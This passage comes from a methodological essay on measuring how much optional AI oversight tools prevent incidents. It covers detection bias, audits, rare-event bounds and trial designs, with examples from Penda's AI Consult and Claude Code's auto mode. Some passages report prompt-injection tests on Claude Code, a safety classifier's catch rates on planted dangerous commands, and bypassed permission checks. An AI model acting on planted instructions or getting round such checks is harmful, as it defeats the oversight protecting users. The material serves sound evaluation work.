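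The same bias occurs if the definition of use leaves out a kind of use. If AI Consult's management plans also prevented harm, a trial that didn't count them as use would exaggerate the benefit of the other prompts.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

The analyst usually can't estimate the direct effect *d* from the two arms alone, but can show how the result depends on it. For the original trial, rearranging the bias formula gives

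CACE = −3.0 − 9*d*

If the button could change the incident rate on unreviewed tasks by up to 0.1 points in either direction, the effect of a review lies between −3.9 and −2.1 points. Allowing for chance widens this range to −6.2 to +0.2, so the trial no longer rules out that reviews have no effect. Analysts also have to justify the range they assume for *d*, ideally before seeing the results.

Analysts can also report how large *d* would have to be to explain the whole result. Here it is −0.33 points, which means the button alone would have to lower the incident rate on unreviewed tasks by a quarter, from 1.33% to 1.0%. Readers can then judge whether that is believable.

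An analyst who isn't willing to limit *d* can calculate bounds without the exclusion restriction. About 2,000 of the control arm's tasks are compliers, and they had between none and all of that arm's 300 incidents. Their risk was therefore between 0% and 15%, compared with 3% in the offered arm. The combined effect of the offer and the review on these tasks could be anywhere from a fall in risk of 12 percentage points to a rise of 3.

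An assumption about the direction of the effect would narrow this range. If having the button can't make operators more careful on unreviewed tasks, the combined effect is a fall of between 3 and 12 points, and the usual estimate of 3 is the smallest benefit consistent with the data. If the button can't make operators complacent, the range is from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3, which doesn't show that reviews help. An evaluator who says only that the exclusion restriction "may not hold" therefore leaves out the likely direction of the failure, which is the most useful information.

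Bounds on the effect of reviewing every task are far wider. Athey and Imbens describe a calculation that fills in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values, without assuming anything about why some cases get the treatment. For the offered arm, this gives a range from a fall of 10.6 points to a rise of 89.4. With a yes-or-no outcome, such a range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

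Sawada's method replaces the exclusion restriction with an assumption about a measurement taken before the trial. Suppose the firm's software gives every task a risk score before the lottery. Since 1.5% of control tasks had an incident, the analyst takes the 300 offered tasks (1.5%) with the highest scores and counts how many operators left unreviewed. If they left 180, the method estimates that the 18,000 unreviewed tasks would have had 180 incidents without the button. They actually had 180, so the estimated direct effect is zero. If operators left 216 of the high-scoring tasks unreviewed, the expected incident rate without the button would be 1.2%, compared with the actual 1.0%, and the estimated direct effect would be −0.2 percentage points.

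This calculation assumes that operators skip the same share of high-scoring tasks as they do of tasks that would go wrong without the offer. Sawada calls the underlying assumption rank similarity. The assumption fails if operators notice dangers that the score misses, because they would then skip fewer of the tasks that would go wrong. The method works best where operators have few useful hunches, but weighting would also work fairly well there.

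### Checks that can refute the assumptions

Researchers can check the exclusion restriction directly by comparing the arms on tasks where nobody could have used the tool. For example, the button might appear on every offered task even though the software can't read certain files. If incidents on tasks with those files differ between the arms by more than chance would explain, the offer has a direct effect. Andresen and Huber list this kind of comparison among existing tests, and the unflagged children in Nashville are a real example.

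For this check to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.0% to 0.9%, the firm would need about 148,000 unreadable tasks in each arm, more than seven times the total number of tasks per arm in the trial. Operators may also behave differently on these tasks if they know the tool can't help.

Another test checks whether the unreviewed tasks in the offered arm had more incidents than the whole control arm. Under the exclusion restriction they should not, because the control arm contains the same kind of tasks plus the compliers. The invented trial passes, with 180 incidents compared with 300. But the estimated benefit would disappear if complacency raised the incident rate on unreviewed tasks to 1.33%, and the trial would not fail this test until the rate exceeded 1.67%.

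Andresen and Huber propose a test for thresholds of use, in which the analyst calculates the difference in use between the arms at every possible threshold. If the chosen threshold is valid, this difference should never decrease as the threshold rises to the chosen level, and never increase as the threshold rises further. In the example with heavy and light users, the difference is 20 points for any use and 10 points for reviewing every task. A threshold of any use passes the test, and a threshold of three-quarters fails it.

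Andresen and Huber stress that passing tests like these doesn't establish that an instrument is valid, even in a very large sample. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* adds that the test and the main analysis must define treatment in the same way. If a firm counts every button press as treatment when it tests its assumptions, but then reports the effect of heavy use, it hasn't tested the assumptions behind the effect it reports.

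## Measuring incidents that are rare or that the tool itself reveals

In the invented trial, the firm notices every incident, whether or not anyone reviewed the task. Real firms notice when an agent takes down a website, but they miss some incidents, and a wrong setting or an exposed password can go undiscovered for months. A review makes such faults easier to trace because it leaves a description of what the agent planned to change.

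Suppose the firm normally notices half of all incidents, but notices every incident on a reviewed task:

| | Actual incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Offered arm, reviewed tasks | 60 | 60 |
| Offered arm, unreviewed tasks | 180 | 90 |
| Offered arm, total | 240 | 150 |
| Control arm, total | 300 | 150 |

The tool prevented a fifth of the incidents, but the records show no difference between the arms.

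### Detection bias

Epidemiologists call this detection bias. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, define it as a systematic difference between groups in how outcomes are determined, caused by knowing who received which treatment. One of their examples is a study that found more diabetes among people who started taking statins. Those people may have seen their doctors more often, giving them more chances to be tested for diabetes.

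The error affects all three estimators because they all use the recorded incidents. The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is 0.75% − 0.75% = 0. The complier average causal effect is zero divided by 10%, which is still zero. Weighting fails too, because in the example with production tasks, the recorded incident rate would be 5% on production tasks and 0.5% on other tasks, with or without a review, so every rule of use would appear to leave the same risk of 0.95%. The lottery and the weights make the tasks comparable, but they don't correct for unrecorded incidents.

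On the reviewed tasks, the size of the error follows from

recorded risk ratio = true risk ratio × (share noticed with a review / share noticed without one)

Here that is 0.5 × (1/0.5) = 1, so the tool appears to have no effect. If the firm normally noticed 80% of incidents, it would record 204 in the offered arm and 240 in the control arm, and the estimated ITT effect would shrink from 0.30 points to 0.18. If it normally noticed 40%, it would record 132 in the offered arm and 120 in the control arm, and the tool would look harmful.

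Missed incidents distort the estimate less when the firm misses the same share in both arms. If it noticed half of all incidents regardless of review, it would record 120 incidents in one arm and 150 in the other. The relative reduction would still be 20%, but the reduction in percentage points would halve and the estimate would be less precise.

The bias can also make a tool look more effective than it is, because an operator who has seen a clean review may not look for a fault afterwards. Núñez and Matthews describe a similar problem in a trial of surgical masks, where participants reported their own symptoms. People assigned to wear masks may have felt protected and been less likely to blame a cough on an infection.

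### Choosing and checking the outcome

Some outcomes are harder to miss than others. Núñez and Matthews rank death from any cause as the least vulnerable to detection bias and patients' reports of headaches or anxiety as among the most vulnerable. For the firm, an outage of the live service would be much less vulnerable than "a serious mistake by the agent".

The firm can also take its outcomes from a system unconnected to the tool, such as its outage tracker or its record of restored backups. Núñez and Matthews consider routine records less vulnerable than questionnaires or phone calls by investigators, though such records still depend on how people behave. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute. In drug safety, regulatory guidance advises against using them to calculate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

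To check for detection bias, the firm could use a negative control outcome, which is one that the tool can't affect but that people notice in the same way as the incidents of interest. For example, it could count faults that were in the files before the agent began. A review can uncover an old fault but can't have prevented it, so a higher count in the offered arm would suggest that reviews are uncovering more faults. A control that people notice in a different way from the incidents can miss this bias. The statin study used peptic ulcers, which usually cause symptoms, while doctors often find diabetes by screening people who feel well. A similar number of ulcers in both groups therefore couldn't rule out extra screening for diabetes.

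### What an audit costs

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of tasks from both arms, checking each one for incidents regardless of how it appeared to end. Auditors should not know which arm a task came from or whether anyone reviewed it, so the firm has to remove the tool's output from the files they see.

Earlier reviews cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its effect by 27% to 68%, depending on the outcome. But *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* cites a study that found no difference between trials with and without blinded assessors, though those trials may have differed in other ways. Blinding costs the firm little compared with the audit.

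Auditing 5% of the invented trial means checking 1,000 tasks per arm. Even if the auditors miss nothing, they will find only about 12 incidents in the offered arm and 15 in the control arm. The estimated effect is correct on average, at −0.3 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.7.

The firm can get more from the same audit by using it to correct the records. The auditors would find about 24 incidents on unreviewed tasks, nine in the offered arm and 15 in the control arm, and about half of them would already be in the records. If the firm notices the same share of incidents on all unreviewed tasks, it can divide those recorded counts by 0.5:

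control arm: 150/0.5 = 300

offered arm: 60 + 90/0.5 = 240

The interval for this estimate is much narrower, from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of 0.1. It still includes zero, partly because 24 incidents are too few to estimate the share noticed precisely.

Auditors will find more incidents if they oversample risky tasks. Suppose a risk score calculated before the lottery identifies the 2,000 tasks per arm that operators would want to review. The auditors check 500 of those and 500 of the other 18,000. They find about 20 incidents in the offered arm and 35 in the control arm. To estimate the total for each arm, they weight each risky task by 2,000/500 = 4 and each ordinary task by 18,000/500 = 36. The weighted totals are 240 and 300, which are the correct totals for the two arms.

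But finding more incidents doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. Oversampling risky tasks gives a standard error of about 0.58 points, compared with 0.52 for the simple random audit, because each incident on an ordinary task now counts as 36. Oversampling helps when most incidents occur on risky tasks, but in this trial 60% of the control arm's incidents occur on ordinary ones.

The gain is larger if the firm is willing to assume that the tool changes nothing on ordinary tasks, because it can then audit only risky ones. If it checked 1,000 risky tasks per arm, it would find about 30 incidents in the offered arm and 60 in the control arm, a fall of 3 percentage points with an interval from 1.2 to 4.8. The score must use only information from before the lottery.

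### When there are few incidents or none

The incidents that worry managers most may be far rarer than 1.5%. If one task in 10,000 ended in disaster and the tool prevented a fifth of them, a trial would need about 3.5 million tasks per arm for 80% power.

A small trial may have no incidents. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that a record of zero complications doesn't mean zero risk. They recommend the "rule of three": if nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit for the risk is 3/*n*. This limit is the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If each case has a risk *p*, the chance of no incidents in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

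If the firm offered the tool on 200 tasks and recorded no incidents, the risk could therefore still be as high as 1.5%, the same as in the control arm. That limit assumes the firm notices every incident. If it notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

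The rule also works only if the cases are independent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers planted malicious instructions in material that Claude Code would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the limit is closer to 3/72, or 4%.

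That zero also doesn't show how much auto mode's classifier contributed. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, and at that rate we would expect less than one success in 720 attempts. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty with a different safeguard. In 288 runs of Claude Code, the agent never proposed a harmful action even without protection, so the experiment couldn't measure how well the safeguard works.

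### Near misses and other substitutes

When incidents are too rare to compare, an evaluator can count something more common that leads to them. The firm might count dangerous changes that reach the live systems, whether or not they cause harm. Suppose these are ten times as common as incidents, so that the rates are 15% without the offer and 12% with it. A trial would then need about 2,000 tasks per arm instead of 23,000.

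A substitute for counting rare incidents has to measure events that can lead to harm and that occur after the tool acts. Counting the dangerous changes an agent proposes would not work, because the agent proposes them before the review, so a successful review leaves the count unchanged. Warnings would be a worse measure, because they increase as operators use the tool more. Near misses that only the tool reports would also bring back detection bias.

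Even a well-placed substitute can mislead if the tool mainly stops dangerous changes that would have done no harm. In an arm of 20,000 tasks, offering the tool might cut dangerous changes from 3,000 to 2,400. If none of the 600 stopped changes would have caused an incident, there would still be 300 incidents, and the chance that a dangerous change causes one would rise from 10% to 12.5%. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that this chance is the same with and without the tool.

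Process measures, which record what people do, are often further from the harm. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. On two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the required automatic checks. The researchers traced how far participants got towards fixing it, in a first round of tasks and in a second round after participants had seen their results:

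| Step reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's risks | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

The share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% between the rounds, but an evaluator who counted only whether people did extra checking would have found no change. Confidence was also a poor measure. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A process measure can also improve without a clear improvement in the outcome. In the AI Consult trial, experts rated treatment plans higher, but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

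### Building an estimate from measured steps

An evaluator who can't count enough incidents can instead measure each step between the tool and a prevented incident, then multiply. Gaube and colleagues identify similar ingredients when they say that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. For an optional tool,

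share of incidents prevented = share of would-be incidents in used cases × chance of a catch × chance that a catch is acted on in time

A would-be incident is one that would happen without the tool. The invented trial has 300 would-be incidents in each arm, of which 120 (40%) occur on tasks that operators review when they can. Suppose the reviews flag 75 of the 120 (62.5%) and operators act successfully on 60 of the 75 (80%). The tool then prevents 40% × 62.5% × 80% = 20% of would-be incidents, the same reduction as in the whole trial.

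It is tempting to start with take-up instead, because the log provides it. Operators review 10% of tasks and a review prevents half of the incidents on them, which seems to give 10% × 50% = 5%. That is a quarter of the right answer, because operators choose tasks that are four times as risky as the average. The correct starting figure is

share of would-be incidents in used cases = take-up × (risk in used cases / average risk) = 10% × (6% / 1.5%) = 40%

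with both risks measured without the tool. If operators chose tasks at random, the two risks would be equal and take-up would be the right figure. If they mostly reviewed safe tasks, take-up would exaggerate the benefit.

Epidemiologists make the same mistake when they estimate how much disease a risk factor causes. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, compare two formulas. The common one uses the share of the population exposed to the risk factor, and the other uses the share of disease cases exposed. In their invented example, 45% of people have high blood pressure, but 60% of disease cases occur among them. Removing high blood pressure would prevent 20% of cases, as the formula based on cases correctly estimates, but the common formula gives 18.4%. The firm's error is much larger because its operators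 are so selective.

*Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) derives the general rule for preventive treatments. The overall share of outcomes prevented is the average of the shares prevented in each group, weighted by each group's share of the outcomes. For the firm, that is 40% × 50% for tasks that operators review plus 60% × 0% for tasks they don't, or 20%.

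The share of incidents that would happen on reviewed tasks without the reviews, 40% here, is hard to measure because incidents that the tool prevents don't appear in the records. In the offered arm, 60 of the 240 incidents (25%) happened on reviewed tasks, which understates the share because reviews prevented some incidents there. If seeded tests show that reviews prevent half, the analyst can estimate that 60/0.5 = 120 incidents would have happened on those tasks without reviews, or 120/(120 + 180) = 40% of the total. A firm with a control arm could instead let operators there request reviews, record the requests without providing the reviews, and count the incidents on those tasks.

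The probability at each later step must also apply to the cases that reach that step. For example, the chance of a catch must be the chance for would-be incidents on tasks that operators review, since those tasks may involve more obvious dangers than others. The product also omits the tool's effects outside these steps, such as making operators careless on unreviewed tasks or breaking a change that would have worked.

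The uncertainty in each step also adds to the uncertainty in the product. An analyst can estimate a range for the product by drawing a value for each step at random from its plausible range, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. This is better than multiplying the lowest plausible value for every step, which is too cautious because the values are unlikely to all be that low at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same point about the rule of three, where combining several upper limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies.

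### Anthropic's planted commands

A seeded test plants a harmless case that looks dangerous to see whether anyone catches it. It can measure how likely a catch is without waiting for real incidents. Anthropic used one in 2026 to compare people to auto mode's classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

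Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands. The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
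| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. When they disagreed, the classifier was right 800 times and the tester six times. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The table also suggests that having these testers check the commands the classifier allowed would have added little, since they caught only six of the 116 dangerous ones.

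People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but the drop could also reflect who was being tested. Testers who click through quickly may get through more prompts, and so see more of the dangerous commands that appeared late.

The experiment measured catches but not false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier post from Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate, but only for an earlier version of the classifier. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents.

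### From a seeded test to real work

The 13.6% and 89% figures apply only to dangerous commands that reach a person or the classifier. In real work, many commands reach neither. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and in auto mode the agent can edit files inside the project without a classifier check. Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits later, but an estimate of incidents prevented has to account for incidents that begin with them.

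The testers also weren't working on their own code, so some may have approved a destructive command because they had nothing to lose. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that, among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This supports the view that real users miss dangerous commands, but the survey can't show whether they miss 86% of them.

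People can miss more in real work than in a laboratory test, even though the stakes are higher. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same scans in a laboratory session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how rare cancer is in ordinary screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites laboratory results that support this explanation, in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half of the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

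A test with many planted cases can therefore overstate how well people do. Planting one command per session, as Anthropic did, reduces this problem, although dangerous commands are probably even rarer in real work. Frequent planting can also change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets led participants to find more real ones, but false alarms almost tripled.

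The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's usual mistake on real actions was subtler. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the earlier version missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Detection bias also affects this set, because it contains only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

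Anthropic commissioned the experiment and has an interest in the result. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the counts more trustworthy but doesn't show whether the commands were a fair selection. The post doesn't give the number of distinct commands. If there were only a few, the classifier's 937 catches were largely repeats of the same test, and its 89% catch rate is less certain than the sample of 1,053 suggests.

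To estimate how many incidents auto mode prevents in real use, an evaluator would still need several figures:

| Figure | What Anthropic's posts provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of would-be incidents on actions that the classifier checks | A list of the kinds of action that skip it | How many incidents begin with those actions |
| Chance of a catch | 89% of planted commands, and 83% of 52 real actions in an earlier test | The rate for a representative set of real dangerous actions |
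| Chance that a catch prevents the harm | After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user | How often the agent does the same harm by another route |
| Rate of would-be incidents | Examples of incidents | How many there would be per 1,000 sessions without the classifier |

Suppose that 70% of would-be incidents involve actions the classifier checks, that it catches 83% of those, and that 90% of the blocks prevent the harm. Auto mode would then prevent 70% × 83% × 90% = 52% of incidents, well below the 89% from the seeded test. If one session in 100 would have an incident without auto mode, then auto mode would prevent about one incident per 190 sessions. If the rate is one in 10,000, it would prevent about one per 19,000 sessions.

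## Designing and reporting an evaluation when use will be uneven

Before launch, a team decides who gets the tool, when they get it and what the software records. These decisions largely determine which effects the team can estimate later. If the imaginary firm gives everyone the review button on the same day, it will have no control arm and can't create one later through analysis.

### Randomising tasks, operators or sites

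The invented trial randomized each task separately. This design needs the fewest tasks, but each operator has the button on some tasks and not on others, so anything operators learn from the tool also helps them on the control tasks.

Clinicians at Penda Health seem to have learned in this way. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of version 2.0 of AI Consult to about half of Penda's clinicians. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. Among the others, whose visits the software checked silently, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. If Penda had randomised visits, clinicians would have applied what they had learned in control visits too, and the tool would have looked less useful.

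Penda randomised clinicians instead, but the clinicians still shared patients and talked to each other. The researchers excluded 1,166 visits handled by clinicians from both groups, which mostly resulted from handovers at shift changes. One clinician reported that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool.

Randomising whole sites would prevent most of this spillover, but it takes far more data. Suppose each of the firm's sites handles 2,000 tasks and the intraclass correlation is 0.005. Each arm would then need about 11 times as many tasks as it would if individual tasks were randomised. Those tasks would be spread over about 128 sites, whereas Penda's study had 15 clinics.

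| Unit | Spillover | Tasks needed per arm | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | High, because operators carry lessons from one task to the next | 23,000 | Low, because the button comes and goes |
| Operator | Moderate, because colleagues talk and share work | 46,000 (100 tasks per operator, correlation 0.01) | Good for a tool that individuals choose to use |
| Site | Low, unless staff move between sites | 255,000 (2,000 tasks per site, correlation 0.005) | Highest, because managers can train staff and change routines as they would in a full launch |

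The unit of randomisation also changes what the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect includes. When a trial randomises sites, the effect includes the benefit of lessons that colleagues pass on to each other, which suits a firm planning to install the tool everywhere. For most firms, randomising operators is a reasonable compromise.

An evaluation can also randomise after people have been offered the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess discuss randomising the recommendation a person sees in each case. A tool's designer could use this to learn which kinds of warning improve decisions, but a buyer would still need a comparison with people who don't have the tool.

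### Encouraging use when everyone has access

A firm that has already installed the tool can use an encouragement design, in which everyone has access and the firm encourages a randomly chosen group to use it, through means such as reminders, training or a default setting. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* gives the example of a new feature that is on for every user and promoted to a random group with a banner.

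Suppose operators at the firm now review 20% of tasks without prompting and 30% when they get a reminder. They still review the 2,000 riskiest tasks in each arm. Suppose also that a review halves the 1% risk on each of the other tasks.

| Tasks | Number in each arm | Incidents without reminder | Incidents with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with or without a reminder | 4,000 | 70 | 70 |
| Reviewed only with a reminder | 2,000 | 20 | 10 |
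| Not reviewed in either arm | 14,000 | 140 | 140 |
| Whole arm | 20,000 | 230 | 220 |

The ITT effect of the reminder is 1.10% − 1.15% = −0.05 percentage points. Since the reminder raises use by 10 points,

effect of a review on compliers = −0.05 / (0.30 − 0.20) = −0.5 percentage points

which is correct, because a review lowers the risk on those 2,000 tasks from 1% to 0.5%. Dividing by 30% would give −0.17 points, because it would spread the benefit over 4,000 tasks that operators would have reviewed anyway.

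The same tool had a 3-point effect on compliers in the original trial, but those were the tasks that worried operators most, whereas the reminder adds only ordinary tasks. Management can use the new trial to decide whether to send reminders, but not to estimate the tool's overall effect, because both arms have the tool.

A trial of a weak encouragement must also be very large. Detecting a 0.05-point difference with 80% power would take about 700,000 tasks per arm. If the firm instead ran a review unless the operator declined it, use might rise from 20% to 90%. About 12,000 tasks per arm would then be enough, if operators paid as much attention to these default reviews as to ones they requested.

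The encouragement must satisfy the exclusion restriction, as *Constrained Design of a Binary Instrument in a Partially Linear Model* (2024) points out. Training is the type most likely to violate it, since an operator who learns to spot faults will have fewer incidents even without a review. A reminder that describes past disasters may make operators more careful in general, so a plain one is safer. A default need not teach or warn anyone, but operators may become less careful if they assume the software has checked everything.

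### Staggered rollout

When a firm can't launch everywhere at once, it can randomise the order in which teams get the tool. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every team starts without the tool and ends with it. Changes over time can be mistaken for the tool's effect, because most observations without the tool come from early months and most with it come from late ones.

Suppose four equally risky teams receive a useless tool one after another, while the firm's agents improve for unrelated reasons:

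| Month | Incident rate in every team | Teams without the tool | Teams with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0 | 4 |

If all teams handle the same number of tasks each month, the average incident rate is 1.4% without the tool and 1.2% with it. The tool seems to prevent a seventh of incidents, although within each month the rate is the same with and without it.

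Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, describe the standard correction, which gives each period its own baseline:

outcome = period effect + θ × (1 if the team has the tool, 0 if not) + team effect + random error

Here θ is the effect of having the tool. In the example, θ is zero once the period effects account for the falling rates.

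Their case study followed 10 midwifery teams and 2,864 women. It tested whether a training package led more women to receive a membrane sweep, a procedure that makes it less likely that doctors will have to induce labour. The package seemed to help, but the estimated effect changed direction when the researchers adjusted for time. Of the 32 published stepped-wedge trials they reviewed, only 17 clearly allowed for trends over time in their main estimate.

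The basic model also assumes that every team has the same trend and that the tool's effect is constant. A constant effect is doubtful for an optional tool. Use of the first AI Consult rose from 4% to 47% in eight months, so its effect would probably have grown too. Hemming and colleagues show how to let the effect vary by period or by team, but a firm with only four teams would have too little data to estimate much variation.

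### Coaching and AI Consult

Efforts to raise use can change what a study measures, as in Penda's 2025 rollout of AI Consult. Clinicians were randomly assigned within each clinic, and the analysis included 57 with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report a headline total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

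During an induction period from 30 January to 28 February, clinicians had initial training but little further encouragement. The main period ran from 1 March to 18 April. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with AI Consult, relative to those without it, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
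|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The main-period figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

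Managers had noticed in the first month that clinicians often ignored red alerts. They tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's final check of some part of the record still found a serious problem. The software also ran silently for the control group, so they could calculate this share for both groups. It started at 35% to 40% in each.

Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool. Managers and respected colleagues explained its value and discussed real cases in which acting on an alert had improved care. Each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

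Korom and colleagues credit the larger effect in the main period partly to this campaign, but Penda had also made the software faster, adjusted its alert thresholds and fixed a problem that sometimes kept red alerts from appearing. It is also uncertain whether the effect on errors grew. The published intervals imply *p*-values of about 0.07 for the change between periods in the effect on treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors, and the effect on the choice of tests shrank.

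The left-in-red rate is also less reliable once managers rank clinicians by it, because they can clear an alert by rewriting the record without changing the patient's care. The rate still had some connection with quality, since physicians found more treatment errors in visits left in red (68%) than in visits left in green (34%).

Penda's main-period result therefore estimates the combined effect of AI Consult and the coaching campaign, compared with neither. A clinic group that plans to coach its staff in the same way can use that estimate. The induction figures aren't a reliable substitute for a group that plans to buy only the software, because the software was slower during induction and still changing.

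*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against combining an AI tool with extra training for this reason. The advice suits a researcher who wants to measure the effect of the software alone, but a buyer may need to test the software and training together. Penda could have served both by also randomly assigning coaching among the 57 clinicians with AI Consult, although the comparison would have been imprecise with so few people.

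### Claude Code's change of default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans on 14 August 2026, the change worked much like an encouragement. People who had never chosen a default received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. People who had set a different default might see one prompt inviting them to switch. Nothing changed for anyone with a pinned setting, and all users could still change modes.

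The compliers are sessions that ran in auto mode because of the change. Sessions already in auto mode are always-users, and sessions with a pinned manual setting are never-users. Many compliers would otherwise have run with manual prompts, the old default. The result would therefore provide much less evidence about people who had chosen to bypass checks, although auto mode might help them most.

The change permits a before-and-after comparison on the affected plans. A better one would also use Enterprise accounts, where auto mode initially remained opt-in:

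effect of auto mode = (change in incident rate on switched plans − change on Enterprise) / (change in use on switched plans − change on Enterprise)

If use of auto mode rose from 20% to 70% of sessions on the switched plans and from 20% to 25% on Enterprise, the divisor would be 50 − 5 = 45 percentage points. Analysts would need to count incidents in all sessions, not only flagged ones.

This calculation assumes that incident rates on the two kinds of plan would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is hard to defend because Enterprise customers have administrators and may do different work. The comparison would also be short because Anthropic planned to switch Enterprise accounts within about a month.

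A single launch date makes it difficult to separate the effect of the default from other changes at the time. Anthropic had stopped charging for the classifier on the affected plans a week earlier, which gave people another reason to use it. The share of users with a standing permission for shell commands was also growing by about one percentage point a week. A comparison of the ten weeks before the launch with the ten weeks after it would therefore show different habits even if the default had no effect.

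A randomised holdout would have solved this. Anthropic could have left a random tenth of eligible accounts on the old default for a month and compared them with the rest over the same dates. Its announcement mentions no such group. Anthropic did delay the change for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review it, so it evidently considered some delay acceptable. That weakens the objection that a company shouldn't withhold a default it believes is safer.

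The announcement also reports that adopters on Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Since those people chose the mode, the figure may partly reflect how productive they already were. A holdout would have helped separate the mode's effect from their existing productivity.

### Planning for skipped reviews

*E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of the international guidance on estimands, uses the term "intercurrent event" for disruptions such as stopping a treatment early. A skipped review would count as an intercurrent event, but a deleted incident record is missing data, which calls for different methods.

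ICON's *Addendum Issued on Estimands and Sensitivity Analyses* (2018), a contract research company's summary of the draft, lists five strategies for intercurrent events. For skipped reviews they would work as follows:

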